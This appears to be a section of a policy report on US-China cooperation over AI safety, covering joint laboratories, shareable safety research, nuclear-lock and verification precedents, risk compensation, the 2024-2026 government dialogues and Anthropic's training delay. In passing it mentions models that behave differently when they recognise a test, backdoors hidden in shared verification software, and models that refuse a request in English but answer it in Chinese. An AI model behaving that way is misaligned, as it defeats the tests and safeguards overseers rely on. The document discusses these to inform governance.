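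Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory to disarmament because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up cures, inventions and wealth. They considered a simpler agreement in which both states promise to share all their frontier models, but either state could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. They think a joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it remains the best in the world.

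The joint laboratory probably could not remain the best. Each government would have everything the laboratory produced, plus whatever its own researchers found in secret. A hidden national programme would therefore start level with the joint one and need only a modest discovery to pull ahead. Each side would still have to check that the other was not running one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result from a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing firms to keep to a slower pace.

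The equal division of computing power would also be a large concession for whichever country had more. If the United States had 80 of every 100 units that the two countries used to run models, it would have to give up 30. Security would be another obstacle, because researchers would carry methods home and a single site holding the best models would attract spies from around the world. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries because leaks keep the countries level. But security officials would probably respond by dividing the staff into isolated groups, which would prevent the free exchange of ideas that the merger is meant to create.

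### What Apollo–Soyuz and ITER achieved

The Cold War superpowers started two famous joint projects, and in both cases better relations came first. In September 1963 President Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together, but the joint mission never happened. In 1970, after the Americans had won the race to the moon, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the two countries make their spacecraft able to dock, so that each could rescue the other's crews. In Moscow on 24 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement for a joint flight. Two days later, at the same summit, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first treaty limiting missile defences.

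An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for about two days. The United States spent roughly $250 million on the project. The preparations opened up the secretive Soviet programme somewhat, and American astronauts visited the Soviet launch site. But the project was a product of détente and could not sustain it, and relations soon worsened over Angola and then Afghanistan. Plans for another joint flight lapsed, and in 1982 the Reagan administration let the space agreement expire. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

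ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has lasted much longer. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to Ronald Reagan at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, when both leaders were looking for ways to improve relations. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, the year China joined. Seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the founding agreement in 2006. They build most of the parts themselves and share the project's intellectual property, so every member learns how to make the reactor.

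ITER's cost has risen from an early estimate of about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note that the project is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Yet Russia stayed in the project after invading Ukraine in 2022. ITER shows that rivals can keep working together for decades on something they all want, though this work did not prevent quarrels between them.

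ITER had two advantages that a joint AI laboratory would lack. Governments had declassified this kind of fusion research in 1958, and it has little direct military use. No country was eager to pay for such a reactor alone, either. Bucknall and colleagues list sharing costs that no one could afford alone as one reason rivals cooperate, but American companies have had no trouble raising money for frontier AI by themselves. Cost sharing would become a stronger reason to cooperate during a long pause, when investors could no longer expect a quick return from new models.

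### Which safety research rivals could share

Research on safety raises fewer of these problems, but some of it can still strengthen a rival. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research on four risks. Cooperation might advance the world's most capable systems, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives their ratings.

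| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

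Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The two sides can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to disclose. A partner might build a way to fake compliance into the verification software, but the software's developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights from theft.

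Cooperating on evaluations is riskier because a method for discovering what a model can do may also make it more capable. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also requires knowledge that governments keep secret. Shared infrastructure, such as an international computing cluster for safety research, carries the most risk because a member could use it to build dangerous systems.

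Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise governments to avoid the others. They did not compare the benefits of cooperating, which matter for a mutually enticing opportunity. Protocols score so well largely because they record what both sides already know, so neither side learns much from them. Verification looks more useful to a treaty because it is fairly safe to share and an agreement on AI could hardly survive without it.

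### Scientific agreements and joint work in 2026

American and Chinese AI researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most such papers have no foreign co-author.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out research priorities broadly shared by participants at a meeting on 26 April 2025, which drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists from China and the West met in Shanghai and called for limits on AI behaviour that governments could verify. They also wanted developers to show that powerful systems were safe before deploying them.

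A second Singapore meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had participants from 13 countries. The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The document describes much safety research as an "area of mutual interest" and compares it with Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information while competing for customers. Its priorities include common incident reporting and hardware that would let a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing commercial secrets.

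This is good evidence that experts in rival companies agree about which problems matter, but agreeing on an agenda is much easier than carrying it out together. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models in 2025, and in 2026 they came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If a second round was difficult for two firms in the same city, joint testing by American and Chinese firms will be harder.

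Several proposals start with modest exchanges. *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026) suggests joint approaches to classifying risks, assessing safety and attacking models to find their weaknesses. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended technical exchanges about loss of control and about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He thinks these exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits. But these are evaluation problems, so the exchanges he considers most useful fall in one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share.

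### A precedent in nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without a code. It also wanted Soviet weapons to have them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Bucknall and colleagues, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, and that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons.

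In the best-known disclosure, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, talked publicly about the locks at an arms control conference in December 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. It is less clear how much technical detail reached Soviet engineers in private, so the case is stronger evidence of sharing an idea than of transferring a technology. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because the designs might have revealed too much about American warheads.

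The precedent suggests that a leading state will share an AI safety measure when it is simple, separate from the dangerous technology and useful to the giver. Many AI safety methods are not separate from the technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research but also made models much more useful. The American government shared the idea for the locks without asking for anything in return, because it would benefit if the Soviet Union used them.

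### Why safety knowledge is a poor reward

The same motive makes safety knowledge difficult to trade. If researchers publish a method for keeping AI systems under control, every government can use it whether or not it has signed a treaty, so economists would call the benefit non-excludable. In the earlier example of a verified joint pause, a government needs a gain of about 19.6 to sign. Suppose safety research is worth 25 to it. If the government would receive the research anyway, the research adds nothing to the gain from signing, and the whole 19.6 must come from elsewhere. The Greek Cypriots were in a similar position when they could join the European Union without accepting a settlement.

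Members could share the research only with governments that signed, but the threat to withhold it would be weak because an accident abroad could harm members too. Suppose withholding a method raises the chance of a disaster in an outsider's laboratory by one percentage point, and the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to a member. Withholding the method then does the member 10 units of harm on average. A government that understood this could stay out and expect to receive the method eventually.

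Treaty members could more credibly restrict benefits that accompany the knowledge, such as time on a shared computing cluster, training by the people who developed a method, or a vote on what to study next. But free computing power might not make anyone safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper inputs depends on whether performance or safety improves faster as computing power grows. A cluster would need rules about its use, and the paper's model allows for a discount only for developers that commit to a level of safety.

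*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the bargain. A promise of regular payments would fail if the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. Unlike published safety methods, the shared discoveries are valuable because outsiders don't have them.

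When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A laggard very far behind cannot credibly threaten to race, while one that is nearly level may prefer to compete. China Daily cites an October 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores cannot be converted into the theoretical model's units, but a gap closing so quickly might soon be too small. An American government that wanted to keep its lead would also resist the bargain, because it is a form of power-sharing.

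### When safer systems lead to more risk

Better safety methods can also lead developers to build more dangerous systems, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a state can deploy a safer system with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a riskier one with a 20 percent risk. A disaster would mean a loss of 100, and the riskier system would give the state a competitive advantage worth 10. The extra risk adds an expected loss of 15, so the state chooses the safer system. If safety research then cuts the riskier system's risk to 12 percent, the extra expected loss is only 7, so the state switches and the actual risk of disaster rises from 5 percent to 12 percent.

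But if the state fears its rival so much that the advantage is worth 20, it chooses the bolder system from the start, and the same research reduces the actual risk from 20 percent to 12 percent.

Both cases fit *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states that decide when to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, states that are not yet deploying the riskiest systems respond to better safety by taking more risk. This risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety research. Once the states are deploying the riskiest systems, they have less room to increase their risk.

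A choice between only two systems makes the reversal look more likely than it is. With many systems to choose from, a developer would usually take slightly more risk and lose only part of the safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a second model, by Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues, that allows for this. In that model, a safety breakthrough can raise the total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. But competition can still cancel the whole benefit, leaving AI as risky as it was before the breakthrough.

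In this second model, safety research works best when developers are at a performance boundary, where making a system more capable would be prohibitively expensive. Since they cannot respond to better safety by building more capable systems, every improvement in safety reduces the risk. The model leaves out the possibility that better safety methods help researchers push the boundary outwards.

Outside research can also cause a laboratory to do less safety work of its own. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation. A joint programme could lead companies to cut their safety teams even if they did not build riskier systems. Governments could guard against this by requiring each company to maintain its own safety spending before it can use the shared results.

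These models also apply to joint laboratories, which would bring a trailing state level with the leader. Stafford and colleagues find that this reduces the shared risk if the two are bitter rivals and the trailing state is already fairly close, because it would otherwise cut corners to overtake. If the rivalry is milder or the trailing state is far behind, helping it catch up increases the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. These findings give some support to keeping the United States and China level, since they are close competitors, but this depends on how much each would hate to lose.

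### Gains that need both sides

Safety knowledge is easier to offer conditionally when neither side could produce it alone. Two governments that want to monitor each other's data centres both have to trust the equipment. China would have little reason to believe readings from a device that American engineers had designed and tested by themselves, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese device. Each government therefore needs the other's help and can make its own help conditional.

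The Joint Verification Experiment is the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada with their own instruments, and in September American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The two governments agreed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. As with Apollo–Soyuz, relations had improved first, but this project also gave the two sides experience measuring each other's tests, which the treaty needed.

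Countries could also share data about accidents. Suppose each serious incident has a 1 in 20 chance of involving a rare fault, and each country records 20 incidents a year. Each country then has about a 64 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once that year. If two countries combine their records, the chance rises to 87 percent. Because new incidents keep occurring, the benefit arrives gradually, and each side can stop sharing if the other does. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases rely on news reports and that unpublicized incidents may be crucial. Those are also the incidents a company would least want a competitor to see.

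The parties could begin with less sensitive material. In China Daily's report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing" that starts with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments have discussed an official alert system. Cooperation also helps with testing models in many languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Chinese.

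Working together could also help create what Zartman calls a way out. An official in Washington who has received accurate incident reports from Beijing for two years has some reason to expect that Beijing would return a concession with one of its own. Pruitt found that parties who needed each other's help had friendly direct contact before they negotiated, and regular technical work would give the two countries such contact. This work might also increase the number of people on both sides who are ready for an agreement. However, a government that is honest about minor incidents may still cheat if cheating could give it a decisive lead.

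This kind of cooperation does not require a treaty. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety work with China even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. If that is right, the two governments can get most of these gains while still racing. The gains would then prepare them for a treaty without giving them much reason to sign one. Verification tools are the main exception, because much of their value depends on having an agreement to verify.

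### What a pause would change

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing diverts time and resources from safety research, promotes secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the most important research. A pause would free skilled people and computing power for safety work, and a company that had stopped building stronger models would lose less by explaining how its existing ones fail.

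Some of the freed researchers would find their new work restricted too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop the most dangerous research as well as large training runs, so somebody would have to decide which safety projects were safe enough, which is hard to judge in advance. In 2017, researchers published an influential early paper on learning from human feedback. A committee at the time might well have approved the research as safety work without foreseeing how much it would help turn language models into popular products.

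A limit on new models could solve much of the problem of risk compensation. If a treaty caps what developers may build, then like developers at a performance boundary, they cannot use better safety methods as a reason to build something riskier. Governments might instead be tempted to lift the cap early because the systems looked safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out. Partial success in safety research could therefore lead governments to end a pause before a new race would be safe.

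Governments might also lose interest. If a pause made disaster seem distant, finance ministries could cut research budgets, and officials would have less reason to accept the security risks of working with a rival. Anyone who hoped to resume development would still want the research to succeed, but each state would also want to be ahead when the pause ended and might keep its best results to itself. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start that only jointly tested methods would count as grounds for resuming.

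Verification research would become more urgent during a pause, because each government would want to know at once whether the other had really stopped. But the research takes time. In December 1987 the superpowers agreed to hold their nuclear verification experiment, and they needed two and a half years to turn it into finished rules, even while their relations were improving quickly. If Washington and Beijing began similar work only after a pause started, they might have to rely on untested tools for the first few years.

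## US–China talks and company pauses, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, which give some direct evidence about why these two rivals agree to talk. Four explanations are plausible: they fear accidents and misuse, they are bargaining over trade, they hope to gain from cooperating on AI, or talking requires little of them. All four could be true at once, but they predict different things. If fear matters, the governments should start talking soon after an alarming event. If AI is part of a trade bargain, they should exchange AI terms for commercial ones. If they hope for gains, shared benefits should be on the agenda. If they talk only because talking is easy, they should agree only to what they would have done anyway.

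### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American export controls on AI chips.

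The two governments seem to have come for different reasons, like the superpowers in De Dreu's example of the grain talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the meeting as a way to manage risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the other side. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady its relations with the United States. By that reading, China did hope to gain something, but it was a calmer relationship, which has little to do with AI. China also raised a trade issue, chips, but got nothing for it.

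In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The best explanation for the agreement is that neither government had to give up much. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that each government thought the policy was a good idea for its own reasons. The two governments had to negotiate when and where to announce it, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. In the acceptance condition, the concession C was close to zero, so even a favourable headline was enough gain. The Lima statement is therefore poor evidence that either government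 would accept a limit it disliked.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration in January 2025, and the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

### Alarm over Mythos and the Beijing summit

One person quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged President Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the Biden-era dialogue and had found it uninterested. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing. Officials attributed the change to alarm over Mythos in both capitals, according to the same article.

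The timing is good evidence that fear helped restart the talks. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they also had trade disputes to settle, and an AI dialogue would have required just as little of either government, but none followed. The most obvious difference in May 2026 was alarm over Mythos. This is only one comparison, and other things had changed too, but it suggests that neither trade bargaining nor the small commitment required was enough to restart the talks.

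The US and Chinese governments feared a common danger from third parties, which is not quite a mutually hurting stalemate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors". A similar danger led the superpowers to back the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trump also said the United States was leading China "by a lot", so he would not have felt trapped in the race. He wanted some guardrails, but found it "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

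Official accounts do not support reports by some news aggregators that the leaders signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese promises to address shortages of rare earths, buy 200 Boeing aircraft and spend at least $17 billion a year on American farm products, as well as new boards for trade and investment. It does not mention AI. If Chinese restraint on AI had been part of the deal, the White House would have had good reason to advertise it.

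Observers had also watched for a deal on chips, especially after Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, boarded Trump's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. But the summit did not address American controls on chips, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

### Advice to keep chips and models out of the talks

In their July commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended leaving the most attractive items off the agenda. They wanted technical experts to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, without either side trading concessions. They called this approach "parallel", a word they borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt safety measures because it thought them sensible, whatever the other did.

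They had a different reason for excluding each item:

- **Export controls.** Members of Congress who want tighter limits on chip sales can still support safety cooperation if the talks don't threaten those limits. Equally, the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the purpose of the export controls.
- **Access to American models.** Chinese institutions might find the best models useful for cyber defence, but sharing them had become politically toxic in Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June the American government ordered limits on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and it later kept the more capable of them for approved American users.
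- **Open models.** Most leading Chinese models are free to download. China would see pressure to restrict them as a hidden attempt to make its industry less competitive, and the American government itself encourages open models. The experts could still discuss how to make such models more secure.

MacCarthy and Schonander rejected the idea of a deal in which China would get better chips in return for restricting its open models. They also partly blamed the failure of the Geneva talks on the US sending technical experts while China sent political officials, which let the discussion drift into trade and politics.

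Others wanted more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hoped for safety agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities, though he too wanted to keep export controls separate. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested that the governments define red lines for uses such as AI-enabled cyber operations.

The Brookings advice is sensible for starting talks between governments that distrust each other, because they give up little by attending. It is less helpful for concluding a treaty. With parallel action, each side gets whatever the other decides to do without having to earn it, so the benefits are not conditional. If Zartman is right that negotiations need attraction to conclude, negotiators would eventually have to bring chips or model access back into the talks, or find something else both governments want as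 much. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this difficulty because they don't think the dialogue should aim at a binding treaty, or even at shared norms.

### The September agreement

Expectations for the first meeting were low. In July, Triolo predicted that the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries met in the United States in September as part of their eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent, who handles trade talks with China, led the American side.

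Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text said "in November".

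Trade provided the occasion for these talks. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments used the same summit to extend their trade truce by two months and continue work on tariff cuts and rare earths, and China agreed to import more American coal. But discussing AI and trade at the same summit does not show that they were part of the same bargain. Neither government said it had accepted the AI channel in exchange for a commercial concession, and a communication channel is hardly valuable enough to justify one.

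The plans for the next round mostly concerned danger, although the word "benefits" might suggest that the two governments hoped for shared gains. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics. The first was how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. The third was China's wish for a full part in the discussion, with more countries' voices heard. A Chinese participant said the negotiators had too little time in September to deal with specifics.

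Those specifics matter because governments can easily agree to a vague channel and then ignore it. Suppose a government loses 3 by sending a warning, through embarrassment and exposed secrets, and gains 10 by receiving one. If each side sends one warning a year, both are better off by 7. But each would gain 10 by receiving a warning and sending none, which makes reporting a prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of future warnings could keep both sides reporting, provided that each can tell when the other has withheld a warning. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after the summit it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel. A government that wanted to hide an accident could therefore decide that it did not qualify.

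### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and his plan did not require either to slow down.

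Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety that week, which suggests that easier access to chips was not what drew China to the AI talks.

The main result on AI was an understanding about military use. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi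 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. In that account, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work.

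Again, the best explanation for the content seems to be that it required little of either side. Commanders in both countries presumably want to decide for themselves when to start a major operation. Fear could explain the subject, but it was also a reason to compete. In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that fears its rival's AI may want both a hotline and a faster race. Trump also told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

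It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have let the date pass. China may also have held off in protest against the new chip controls, though there is no public evidence of this.

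### The attractive items on the table

Governments had plenty to offer each other in these months, as the table shows.

| Item | Who wanted it | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | China | Nvidia's second-tier H200 available under licence, with few orders; controls tightened |
| The best American AI models | Chinese institutions | Anthropic refused access to Mythos |
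| Rare earths | United States | China promised in May to address shortages; Washington was still seeking normal shipments in September |
| Tariff cuts | Both | Planned for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but unfinished |
| Aircraft, farm goods and coal | United States | China promised to buy more |

No official statement ties any of these items to restraint on AI. The two governments mostly exchanged trade concessions for other trade concessions, and the two items closest to AI, chips and models, became harder for China to get while they were setting up the dialogue. Neither government has publicly made an attractive offer in exchange for restraint on AI, so the talks do not show that such offers fail.

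Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, which he thought was many years behind. He has an interest in making the American controls look successful, and Beijing may also fear relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In either case, permission to buy a second-tier chip seems to have been worth less to China than American critics of the sales assumed. To appeal to China, a chip offer would probably have to include better hardware or a more dependable supply. Better hardware would bring the offer closer to power-sharing, and a dependable supply would require a long-term promise of a kind that neither government now trusts.

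This history gives only limited support to the idea that negotiations can open without a painful deadlock. Fear of a common danger brought the two governments into contact, and neither seemed to think it was stuck. But Zartman's claim is about serious negotiation, and neither side has yet asked the other to give up a model, a chip or a line of research. The meetings have so far been closer to exploratory contacts, which require less readiness in Pruitt's theory.

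### What China offers other countries

China has offered benefits to other countries more readily than it has proposed a bargain with the United States. In 2024 it announced a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity, with training and support for digital infrastructure. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese companies add to these offers by releasing open models that anyone can download.

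China also offers these countries a larger voice. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. A country with no frontier developer might well prefer a UN process to a treaty run by two governments, though a UN seat does not guarantee much influence over what Chinese or American companies build.

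These offers do not depend on a promise to limit frontier AI. They are mainly a way to spread Chinese technology and win diplomatic support, which fits Wiaterek and Snoeij's view of benefit-sharing as a form of rivalry. They could also make a future treaty less attractive, because a country that can already get models and training from China gains little from a treaty that offers the same things in exchange for accepting inspections. But if China joined the treaty, it could make part of its help conditional on membership, and a cooperation organisation in Shanghai might then be a useful way to deliver that help.

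MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the bilateral talks separate from China's proposed organisation and from any American-led coalition on AI rules. The two governments could then talk without arguing over who should govern AI worldwide. But a treaty would have to settle that question eventually, since Trump opposes global regulation and China wants other countries to have a say.

### Anthropic's training delay

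On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei asked Congress for rules on AI.

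Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. So the delay may have hurt Anthropic's position, but mostly against other American companies.

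The delay probably set back AI development as a whole by much less than six weeks, because it applied to only one company. Anthropic's rivals could keep training their models, and one of them might have been the first to reach the next dangerous capability anyway.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails, but a company gives up less by supporting rules for everyone than by delaying its own model. By early December there was no sign that a rival had matched the delay or that Washington or Beijing had changed its policy because of it. This is weak evidence against the hope that one developer's delay will persuade others to hold back, because only a few days had passed and a rival might need weeks to decide whether to follow.

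The delay is an even poorer test of how a pause by states would affect treaty negotiations. Both governments still faced almost the same race as before, as in the bargaining model's case of a single company that pauses. If they now lose interest in talks, a short delay at one company can hardly be the reason. Anthropic also acted alone, set its own end date and could resume whenever it chose. It did not face the problems most likely to hold up a treaty, which are trusting a foreign inspector, dividing gains with a rival and giving up a military advantage.

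Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos, which revealed a dangerous capability, had a much greater effect on the two governments. Within weeks, officials who had shown little interest in an AI dialogue were preparing one. A successful pause would lead to fewer such announcements. To find out whether governments would then stop negotiating, researchers would need a pause that covered the leading developers in both countries and lasted long enough for officials to stop expecting another shock.
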